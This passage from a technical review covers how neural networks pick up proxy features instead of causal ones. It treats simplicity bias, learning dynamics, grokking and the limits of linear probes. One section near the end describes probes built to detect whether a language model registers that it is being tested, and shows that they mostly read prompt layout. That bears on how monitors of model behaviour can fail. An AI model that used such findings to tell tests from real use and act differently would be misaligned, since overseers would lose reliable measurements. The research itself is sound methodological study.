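| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 15,100 | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| 180,000 | 54,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 10,000 |

The last column is 10,000 in every row because the environment-specific model has no excess bits per label. The proxy model needs the fewest bits in total up to N = 3,600, where the 0.25 bits per label that the causal model saves add up to its extra 900 bits. The causal model then needs the fewest up to N = 180,000, where its remaining excess of 0.05 bits per label adds up to the 9,000 extra bits that the environment-specific model needs. More data therefore moves the network first towards the causal feature and later away from it.

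The switching points depend on how good the proxy is. If its excess were 0.10 bits per label instead of 0.30, the first switch would come at 18,000 examples. If it were 0.05, the causal model would never need fewer bits than the proxy. The same is true of the corridor's window counter on short walks, where it has no excess.

### Measuring the price of a model

Marty and colleagues estimated the number of bits needed to describe a model using prequential coding, a method that *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also explains and analyses. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network, and the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the network on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. Early blocks take more bits because the network's predictions are still close to chance.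 The receiver ends up with the same trained network as the sender without being sent any weights. The estimate for the model is the total number of bits sent minus the number the final network would have needed to encode the same labels.

Yang and colleagues proved that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, this surplus is on average at least as large as a suitably defined description length of the trained network. On two standard photo datasets, the surplus also had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

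If "easy to learn" means that a network can learn a model from few examples, then saying that networks learn the easiest model comes close to saying that they learn what they learn easily. Marty and colleagues avoid this circularity by measuring how many examples a network needs to learn each feature separately, on data in which they have shuffled all the other features. They then use these measurements to predict which feature a network will use when several compete.

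The test was to classify images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape, which was the causal feature, always matched the label, while its colour matched 75% of the time. A model that used only colour would therefore need about 0.81 excess bits to encode each label, but colour is much easier to learn than shape. The account predicts that models will rely on colour when the dataset is small and on shape when it is larger.

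In another experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape was right only 85% of the time. Colour alone was useless because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. A pattern in the last column of pixels showed which meaning applied, but a network had to memorise 100 such patterns to use colour. Here the account predicts that networks will rely on shape when the dataset is of intermediate size and on the patterns when it is large.

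Marty and colleagues trained small networks on datasets of many sizes, then shuffled each feature in the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. A switch occurred at the dataset size where shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling another. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.976. Making the colour less reliable moved the first switch to a smaller dataset size, and adding patterns to memorise moved the second to a larger one.

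The match is impressive, but the networks had only two hidden layers and the images were simple, because measuring a model's complexity requires training a network from scratch many times. The real networks also switched gradually, using a mixture of features near each switching point, whereas the idealised learner switches from one feature to another all at once.

The account is also consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding that some networks kept using a 95% feature. That feature leaves one bit of uncertainty on 10% of the labels, so replacing it with one that predicts every label saves only 0.1 bits per example. A complex feature that a network can just about learn from N examples might take almost N bits to describe, far more than the 0.1N bits it would save. Making a feature worth using may therefore take much more data than learning it.

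### When a simple feature leaves something undecided

In most of these experiments, one simple feature is almost enough to determine the label. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) studied a case where the simple feature only narrows down the options. A network was trained to label photographs as cars, trucks, cats or dogs. During training, the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and another digit appeared only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore ruled out two labels, and the network needed the photograph to choose between the other two.

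Du then tested all combinations. When the digit was 1, the network classified 99.73% of images as "car" or "cat", and it classified 99% of the dogs in this group as cats. Its overall accuracy was only 49.24%, but it distinguished vehicles from animals with 96.83% accuracy. The network had kept the part of the complex feature that the digit could not replace. It did not have to learn to tell cars from trucks, because the digit already separated them during training.

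In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks largely ignored the complex feature when the simple one completely determined the label. Some of the missing information also seems to have been hard to recover. When Du retrained the last layer of the four-label network on data without the misleading link, accuracy rose to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photographs alone. So networks can retain complex features alongside simple ones, but perhaps only as far as the training task requires them.

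### Does the bias help or harm?

Many researchers think simplicity bias is the reason neural networks work at all. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomly labelled training photographs. Standard networks learned these labels almost perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. When trained on the true labels, the same networks performed well on new photographs. They could have memorised the true labels too, so something must have led training to a solution that also worked on new photographs. Mingard and colleagues (2025) and Wilson (2025) attribute this to a bias towards functions that a short computer program could compute.

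Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explanation has a gap. Classical learning theory has a theorem linking simplicity to performance on new data, but it concerns the simplicity of the whole class of models a method can choose from. If the class is limited enough, a model that does well in training will probably do well on new data, even if every model in the class is complicated. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model. Some bounds do apply to single models, but they are useful only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in an encoding chosen beforehand. A preference for simple models therefore helps when the data contain simple patterns, which they may do partly because of how people collect and organise them.

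The two sides also often have different tests in mind. "New data" in this debate usually means new examples from the training distribution, where a network that recognises waterbirds by the water in the background does well. A preference for simple features can improve accuracy on those examples and still cause failures on data from other distributions.

Even on data from the training distribution, the benefit of a bias toward simple solutions varies by task. Teney and colleagues searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. For image classification, the search found functions much like those already in use, and accuracy barely improved. For many tables of mixed data, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, functions that favoured more complex solutions did better. The gain was larger still on 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, where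 a single activation function learned for all of them averaged 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise distinguishes between kinds of image task and does not treat the bias as good for all of them.

The bias toward simple features can do harm even without a proxy. Bell and Sagun trained a network on equal amounts of data from an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, and a harder one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. The gap in accuracy between the two tasks was larger than when a separate network was trained on each. They found similar effects between racial groups when estimating age from faces, even with balanced data.

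The proxy is also not always the simpler feature. In the corridor, counting all the moves is a shorter rule than the proxy, which counts only the last ten. A network that updates a running summary needs to store only one number to count all the moves, but it would have to remember the last ten moves to apply the proxy. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes as tenuous the common assumption that networks learn proxies faster or represent them more simply.

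*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that the bias can both help and harm within one task. The networks classified handwritten digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. Ordinary gradient descent concentrates on the dominant feature, while Muon, a newer training method, learns several features at a similar rate. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature. Muon did better as the pixel became bright enough to dominate.

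## The order in which features are learned, and what early ones do to later ones

Ordinary gradient descent learns some features much sooner than others, which is part of how it differs from Muon. The order matters because gradient descent learns only from the errors that remain, and a feature the network already uses has removed some of them. A proxy learned first can therefore delay a causal feature, or keep the network from learning it at all.

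### A label that no single input reveals

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, works through this process in a small artificial world. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1, and the label is

y = −x₁x₂.

The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as XOR ("exclusive or"). The third number, x₃, is a proxy that equals the label with probability 1 − λ and otherwise has the opposite sign. The remaining numbers are noise.

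If x₁ is +1, the label is −x₂, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so knowing only that x₁ is +1 doesn't help predict the label. The correlation of x₁ with the label, meaning the average of their product, is therefore 0, and the same is true of x₂. The product of x₃ and the label is +1 with probability 1 − λ and −1 with probability λ, so the correlation of x₃ with the label is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 when λ is 0.1.

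These correlations determine what the network learns first. During training, each example pushes the network's output toward the correct label with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. An untrained network gives every label a probability of about 1/2, so all examples push about equally hard. In a network without hidden units, the total push on each weight is then proportional to the correlation between its input and the label, which is zero for x₁ and x₂ and strong for x₃.

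Hidden units allow the network to learn x₁x₂, but only slowly at first. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its summed input is negative, so at the start it responds to about half of all inputs. This halves the push on its x₃ weight, from 0.8 to 0.4. The push on its x₁ weight comes from the average of yx₁ over the inputs it responds to. Since yx₁ = −x₂, that average is zero unless the unit responds more often to one value of x₂ than to the other. A unit therefore needs some weight on x₂ before it can gain weight on x₁, and vice versa. With 100 input variables and random starting weights, the typical push on the x₁ weight is about 0.04, a tenth of the push on the x₃ weight.

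### Three phases of training

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove what happens next in a network with one hidden layer, trained on a large batch of fresh examples at every step:

1. **Phase Ia** is very short. In each hidden unit, the weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so the unit votes for the label that x₃ indicates.
2. **Phase Ib** is exponential growth. A unit's input and output weights each strengthen the push on the other, so the weight on x₃ compounds. By the end, the network's answer on nearly every input is simply x₃.
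3. **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The network is now confident and correct on the majority examples, those where x₃ matches the label, so they hardly push on any weight, including the weights on x₁ and x₂. The minority examples, where x₃ is wrong, still push hard, but there are too few of them to matter.

The theorem concerns a network trained for about as long as it would need to learn x₁x₂ if x₃ were absent. For a large enough constant C, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), its accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on majority examples and at most d^(−C) on minority examples. As the input length d grows, these accuracies approach 100% and 0%.

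This result depends on a nearly perfect proxy. The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, so that minority examples become vanishingly rare. Only Phase II needs this assumption, since the proxy's early lead also holds for a constant λ. The theorem doesn't cover much longer training.

### When the proxy is sometimes wrong

A constant λ changes the outcome because it limits the proxy's growth. When λ is 0.1, a network that uses only x₃ does best by giving 90% probability to the label x₃ indicates. The push towards x₁x₂ then has strength 0.1 on nine in ten examples and 0.9 on the rest. The average is 0.18, which is 36% of its initial strength of 0.5.

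*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the general factor, 4λ(1 − λ) in this report's notation. It is 19% when λ is 0.05, the share of mismatched birds in the doctored photographs, and 4% when λ is 0.01. A proxy that is sometimes wrong therefore slows the learning of the causal feature but does not stop it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar offer two pieces of evidence, neither of them a proof for a whole network, that the causal feature can eventually overtake the proxy. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the weight on x₃ first grew and then shrank if λ was large enough, and several units learned x₁x₂ at around step 500. The network split into separate groups of units for the proxy and the causal feature, and it never completely unlearned the proxy. They also calculated when the causal feature would overtake the proxy in a simplified model of a single unit. If the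 causal weight starts at 0.001, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this take about 4.6 times as long.

Qiu and colleagues had already seen similar behaviour in experiments with longer products. In one, the label was the product of ten inputs and the proxy was the product of four others. Simpler or more reliable proxies delayed learning of the causal feature more, and even a proxy almost as complex as the causal feature caused some delay. With an unlimited supply of new examples, networks still learned the causal feature perfectly when the proxy was right 99% of the time. With limited data, this delay led to worse final performance.

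Networks sometimes learn parts of the proxy and the causal feature at the same time, rather than learning the proxy first. Qiu and colleagues also found this with "staircase" functions, whose simple parts help a network learn the more complex ones. This is a problem for methods such as Just Train Twice, which use a network's early mistakes to identify the examples where the proxy is wrong. On these tasks, the examples these methods picked overlapped poorly with the real minority.

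Their loss formula also helps explain why networks keep the proxy. Some weight on the proxy still reduces the loss if the network is not yet certain of the answer from the causal feature. For a proxy that is right 90% of the time, the best contribution to the output falls as the causal feature's contribution grows, but only from 2.2 to about 1.1.

### The kernel account

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the proxy's head start with the neural tangent kernel, the approximation for very wide networks that Hermann and colleagues used. For each pair of training examples, the kernel gives the effect of a training step on one example on the network's output for the other. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the training set that training corrects independently of each other. With a squared-error loss, the error along pattern i shrinks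 as

error at time t = starting error × e^(−ηκᵢt),

where η is the learning rate and κᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Suppose one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another. By the time the error along the first has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error along the second is still at 63%.

For a linear network, Lim and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and equally far from the origin, larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. The network therefore first learns whatever distinguishes the large clusters, which in a dataset with a strong proxy are the ones where the proxy predicts the correct label.

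A head start alone would not explain why the proxy still matters after training. The account offers a reason for this too. If every cluster centre is at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

π / (V + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and V is the average variance within clusters. Without any variance, every direction gets a weight of 1, however small its cluster. With V = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% gets only 0.09. A large weight also amplifies random variation in that direction, and a small cluster offers too little benefit to make up for this.

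Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, connect the kernel account to the XOR case. In the same kind of approximation, they prove that a network learns the proxy first if

proxy strength × (1 − 2λ) > causal strength.

The factor 1 − 2λ is the correlation of x₃ with the label. With 5% mismatched birds, the background would need to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the bird for the network to learn it first. Fazla and Hashemi don't define "strength" exactly, so nobody can check this for real photographs. But when they trained a network on the bird photographs and showed it the backgrounds and birds separately, its response to the backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to the birds.

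### Does noise help the causal feature?

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that a network already contains one subnetwork for the causal feature and another for the proxy. They treat each training example as a player in a game. Its strategy is which subnetwork it mainly updates, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and a few examples switch strategies at random.

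Li, Gai and Zhang model training as a game in which each example pushes the network toward either a causal feature or a proxy. The causal strategy can have the highest payoff if every example uses it, but the proxy strategy has the higher payoff if the examples are evenly split. The researchers prove that if each training step uses the whole dataset, all the examples eventually push toward the proxy. With small random batches, they all eventually push toward the causal feature, because chance sometimes puts many examples with the causal strategy in the same batch, where they get high payoffs, and the strategy spreads.

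They acknowledge that their batches do not match real minibatches exactly, because the batches contain "effective" examples, weighted by their influence. They also note that the proxy may be hard to unlearn once a network has learned it very thoroughly.

Their experiments used coloured digits, with colour as the proxy. Training with batches of 128 gave a test accuracy of 98.06%, compared with 97.10% for training on the whole dataset at once. This is weak evidence, because the test images came from the training distribution, where colour still predicted the label. Their direct measurements of bias are more relevant, and showed that smaller batches reduced the networks' reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a benefit from larger training steps, which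 also make training noisier.

### Can these accounts be reconciled?

| Analysis | Network | Key assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | One hidden layer whose features change during training | The proxy becomes almost perfect as inputs get longer | The proxy comes first and suppresses the causal feature |
| Kernel | Linear, with a fixed kernel for the learning speeds | Most examples belong to clusters where the proxy is right | The proxy comes first and keeps more weight |
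| Game | Separate subnetworks for the two features | Both subnetworks already exist | Whole-dataset training favours the proxy, and small batches favour the causal feature |

The assumptions can't all hold for one network at the same time. A linear network cannot compute x₁x₂, so the calculations of Lim and colleagues apply only to causal features that a weighted sum can capture. A fixed kernel also rules out the feature changes that the other two analyses depend on. When the XOR theorem applies, the network has no working causal subnetwork, but the game requires one from the beginning.

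These accounts can, however, describe different stages of learning. The kernel account explains the early lead, the XOR analysis shows when that lead keeps the causal feature from forming, and the game describes how the two features compete once both exist. The simulations with constant λ may link these stages, since separate groups of units did form there.

The disagreement about minibatches is also smaller than it looks. The XOR theorem requires minibatches so large that random differences between them hardly matter, so it doesn't show whether noisy training helps. The game, in turn, gives no reason to expect small batches to create a causal subnetwork where none exists.

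### Learned but outweighed

When a causal feature starts late, the network may never learn it, may learn it but give the proxy more weight, or may learn it and rely on it. Accuracy on mismatched examples can't distinguish the first two outcomes, because the network fails either way.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated them on the bird photographs. They trained networks with different degrees of correlation between bird and background, then tested them on new photographs and on birds against plain grey. These are the accuracies on the worst group:

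| Backgrounds that match the bird in training | New photographs | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds could classify birds well when the background was removed. It had features for recognising birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

Kirichenko and colleagues then kept all the layers of an ordinarily trained network except the last, which turns the final activations into an answer. They trained a new last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the proxy was gender, accuracy on the worst combination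 rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The bird networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned the bird features there. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without such pretraining, on images that joined a simple object and a complex one. Some of these networks got every example in the worst group wrong, yet a new last layer could still recover the complex feature accurately. The exception was the MNIST-CIFAR task in which the digit always matched the label. Of these experiments, it probably comes closest to showing a network that never properly learns the causal feature.

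Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues later compared ordinary training with methods designed to resist proxies in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). The causal features were almost as easy to recover after ordinary training as after the other methods, while the choice of architecture and pretraining made a large difference. However, *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that, in a simplified model, ordinary training is guaranteed to produce good causal features only if they are less noisy than the proxy.

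Some researchers have also reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the original training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this on four standard datasets and found no gain over ordinary training when the balance was the same. The improvement came mainly from a larger share of mismatched examples. The network may already contain the features it needs, but the last layer can learn which ones are reliable only if the data distinguish them from the others.

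Qiu and colleagues found that mostly separate groups of units in their networks carried the proxy and the causal feature. Retraining the last layer reduced the weights from the proxy's units relative to those from the other units.

### Grokking: a late switch to a general rule

In the third case, the network learns the general solution late and then uses it. The best-known example is "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. The early solution in grokking is memorisation rather than a proxy, but it raises the same question of how a later solution can displace an earlier one.

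The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 gives 2. A clock with 97 hours has 97² = 9,409 possible sums. Researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. At first, it answers the training sums correctly but does little better than guessing on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay as the time needed to do well on unseen sums divided by the time needed to do well on the training sums. A network can answer the training sums either by memorising them or by using the rule of addition, but only the rule also gives the answers to the unseen sums.

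*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes how networks at the end of training arrange numbers in circles or spirals in their activations. Each number then corresponds to an angle, and adding angles wraps around automatically, as hours do on a clock.

This describes the solution but doesn't explain why a network would leave one that already fits the training data. A common explanation involves weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights during training. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes that memorisation needs much larger weights than the general rule. Once the network fits the training sums, the penalty gradually reduces the size of the weights from V(memorising) to V(general). If they shrink exponentially at rate γ, this takes roughly

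(1/γ) × ln(V(memorising) / V(general)).

Two tests support the explanation. On modular multiplication, all 20 networks grokked, and with 97 numbers the delay was about 3.5 times as long as for addition, consistent with the larger difference in weight size between the two kinds of solution. On sparse parity, the two kinds of solution do not differ in weight size, so the theory predicts no delay, and the networks showed none.

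There are other explanations of grokking. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) discusses a mathematical theory in which training tends towards effectively simpler solutions. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* argues that the symmetry of the task drives the change to generalisation. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) lists competition between memorising and general subnetworks among the existing accounts. Many of these explanations are compatible, since one may describe the final solution and another what leads training to it.

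The memorising stage isn't inevitable. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes experiments that restricted networks to suit modular addition, for example by limiting the size of their activations. These restrictions greatly shortened the delay and in some cases removed it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reviews training methods that also speed up the switch, including one that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient and makes grokking more than 50 times faster.

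Grokking is a poor reason to expect that longer training will stop a network relying on a proxy. If the weight-decay explanation is right, networks switch to the general rule because it fits the data with smaller weights. But a proxy may need smaller weights than the causal feature, in which case weight decay would favour the proxy. Teney and colleagues saw networks go back to relying on the simple digits instead of the photographs after long training.

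### Early features leave a larger mark

The order in which a network learns two features, and how difficult each is, affect its activations even when the features don't compete. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, so both features mattered equally to the final behaviour.

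The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations each feature explained. Suppose the easy feature shifts the activations by ±3 units along one direction, and the hard feature shifts them by ±1 unit along another. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total, even though the output layer can recover both features without error.

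The easy feature explained far more of the variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. To test whether this was only because the network learned the easy feature first, Lampinen and colleagues trained other networks on the hard feature first. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance.

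Part of the remaining gap depends on what counts as representing the hard feature. A network can compute whether a sum is odd in several ways, and its activations may carry intermediate results. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs. A large gap remained when the networks had learned both features together, but it disappeared when they had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance than the easy one. Learning order and the number of ways to compute a feature seem to explain the gap together.

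The bias isn't universal. Some image networks with connections that skip layers represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster. In some settings, networks trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout (which randomly switches off units) eventually slightly favoured the hard feature.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the small signal affected the network's answers, by shifting the activations along the direction for one feature and watching both outputs. The shift could flip every answer about that feature, and it changed answers about the other feature only when it was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one. A feature that accounts for little of the variance can therefore fully control an output, which is why Lampinen (2025), in *Representation biases*, warns against judging a network's computation by its most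 prominent activations.

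## What probes can and cannot show

A probe can find a feature that accounts for little of the variance in a network's activations, because it looks for one chosen quantity and can ignore everything else. But how to interpret a success depends on what else the probe could have found.

### The procedure

Small worlds suit probes because a simulator can supply the true state at every step. The experimenter

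1. runs the trained network on many inputs and records the activations at one layer,
2. labels each record with the true state,
3. fits a small model that predicts the label from the activations, leaving the network's own weights alone, and
4. scores the predictions on inputs held back from step 3.

For the corridor, a linear probe estimates the walker's position as a weighted sum of the activations. If the state is a category, the probe computes one sum per category and picks the category with the largest sum. *MetaOthello* (2026), which trains networks on variants of the board game Othello, uses 64 linear probes, one per square. Each takes 512 activations and chooses between "mine", "yours" and "empty". It trains them on 100,000 games, with a fifth held back. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) also fits nonlinear probes, with one hidden layer of 128 units, and repeats the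 procedure at every layer of the network to find where the state becomes readable.

Researchers usually score probes that predict categories by accuracy and probes that predict numbers by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

### Did the probe do the work?

A large enough probe can learn a task by itself from any activations that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the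 control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task but had much more capacity to memorise. Cutting it to ten units barely lowered its score, which is a good argument for small probes.

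*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. Selectivity therefore doesn't show whether a probe can *compute* something. In the corridor, if the activations only stored the moves, a linear probe could add them up itself and still do badly on random labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, so a probe that needs more effort has a longer code. At one layer, the accuracies on real and random labels were fairly close (97.5% and 91.9%), but the code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits, figures that Truong (2026) cites in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*.

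A cruder control shuffles the labels across examples. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) did this 999 times for a probe of a language model trained on a board game. The AUC averaged 0.50 and never exceeded 0.61, which the paper takes as evidence that the probe wasn't powerful enough to score well just by fitting labels. But a probe of any size can predict shuffled labels on fresh examples only by chance, so the low scores don't show how much the probe could memorise. Hewitt and Liang's control does measure memorisation, because the same words recur with the same labels in the held-out text.

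### Did training do the work?

Another control is to run the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tried this on a network that builds molecules. The probe's score for drug-likeness was 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and no other property differed by more than 0.036. The input format and the architecture made these properties readable even before training. Freeborn notes that probes for the Othello board, by contrast, fail on an untrained network.

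Training may have added something even when a probe is about equally accurate on trained and untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. Its selectivity, however, was 31.4 on ELMo's layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. On the untrained network, the probe probably relied more on recognising individual words.

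### Was the answer already in the input?

Li and colleagues count a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the raw input. This condition matters a good deal in practice. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied it to well-known evidence that language models contain maps and timelines. The baseline was static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words appear near which others. The average of the vectors for the words in a name predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and the year in which historical figures died with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Activations from the language model Llama-2-7B gave 0.87 and 0.78, respectively.

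The language model clearly does better, but mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. A predictor that knew only each place's country would reach about 0.96 without any map. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, every set of activations or word vectors predicted that continent's coordinates worse than always guessing their average. This failure had not shown up with random splits, because they test new places in countries the probe was trained on.

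Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the baseline into a scale. The floor is the best score available from a stated set of simple inputs, the ceiling is the best available from the full input, and

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For places worldwide, short letter sequences in the names are enough to score 0.61, and published probes close 63–77% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. For places in New York City, the baseline is 0.33 and the published probes score 0.22 and 0.36, so those probes don't show much. A linear probe for the colours of Othello discs also fell below its baseline, scoring 0.74 when knowing who placed each disc was enough for 0.80.

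### A probe can succeed on a proxy

Suppose that the state and a proxy are each 0 or 1 equally often and agree on 95% of inputs, and that a network encodes only the proxy, in a single activation. A probe trained to predict the state will output the proxy and score 95%. On inputs where the state and the proxy are independent, they agree half the time, so the probe's score falls to 50%.

This probe could pass every control above. It has only one weight, so it can't memorise random labels. If the proxy takes some computation to extract, a probe on the raw input or on an untrained network would also do badly. Passing the controls therefore shows that training produced something correlated with the state, which could be the proxy rather than a representation of the state itself.

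A score reliably above 95% would show that the activations carry more than this proxy. A score of exactly 95% could come from either the proxy or a noisy encoding of the state. We can often tell which without new data by looking only at the inputs where the state and the proxy disagree. On these inputs, the noisy encoding is still right about 95% of the time, while the proxy is always wrong. A thousand held-out inputs contain about 50 disagreements, which is enough to detect a difference that large.

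The probe is itself a classifier trained on data in which the proxy works, so it can learn the proxy for the same reasons networks do. This can happen even when the network encodes both the proxy and the property it stands in for.

| The network encodes | Original probe, original data | Original probe, independent data | Probe retrained on independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proxy | 95% | 50% | 50% |
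| Only the state | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both, with the proxy easier to read | 95–100% | 50–100% | 100%, given enough data |

If a probe's accuracy drops sharply on independent data, the drop shows what the probe was using, but not whether the network also represented the state. Testing that requires retraining the probe on the independent data.

### Probes that read the format

Recent work on language models has found this problem in real data. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that are supposed to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Such probes usually learn from benchmark questions on one side and ordinary user requests on the other, so the purpose of a prompt goes along with its layout. Devbunova added the two missing combinations, user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and conversational prompts from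 a test set. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the layout. Devbunova concludes that the retrained probe had learned the purpose, but I think the evidence for that is weaker.

 

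All the user requests came from one collection, whatever their layout, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection. Both probes also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use, although those prompts exist only for testing.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to tell which of three kinds of reasoning a question called for. It scored 100%, but fell to chance (33.5%) after they removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They conclude that the probe had detected only format. But each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the source necessarily removed any linear trace of the reasoning too. These data therefore can't show whether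 the probe detected format or reasoning. Testing that would require datasets that each contain several kinds of reasoning.

A trained probe's accuracy is more informative on data where the suspected proxy fails. Garg re-examined probes for whether a statement is true. In two datasets of number comparisons, the wording alone predicted the truth with 97–99% accuracy, so high probe scores there meant little. Yet probes trained on those two datasets reached 97% on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier trained on the same wording scored 49%. However, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes often fail when moved between tasks.

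### Decodable but not needed

A probe may correctly detect a property that the network does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe still identified tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.79% accuracy. Accuracy was 82.93% for a network of the same design trained on an equally large sample without the tense restriction, and guessing would give 50%.

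Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell to about 63% and 64%, still above chance and nearly equal.

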